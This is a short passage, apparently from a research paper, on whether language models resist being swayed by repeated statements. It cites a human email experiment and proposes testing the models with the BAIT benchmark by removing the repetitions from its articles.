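Even a perfect score would not show that a model resists repetition. In Weaver and colleagues' email experiment, students who correctly reported that one person had written all the copies still thought the opinion was more widely shared. Models may also fail to use what they notice. Shao and colleagues cite two studies in which recognising signs of a report's origin or reliability did not ensure that a model used them. Researchers could test the link directly with *BAIT* by removing the repeated statements from each article,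 asking models to rate the claim in both versions, and checking whether the models that found the repetition were also those whose ratings stayed the same.
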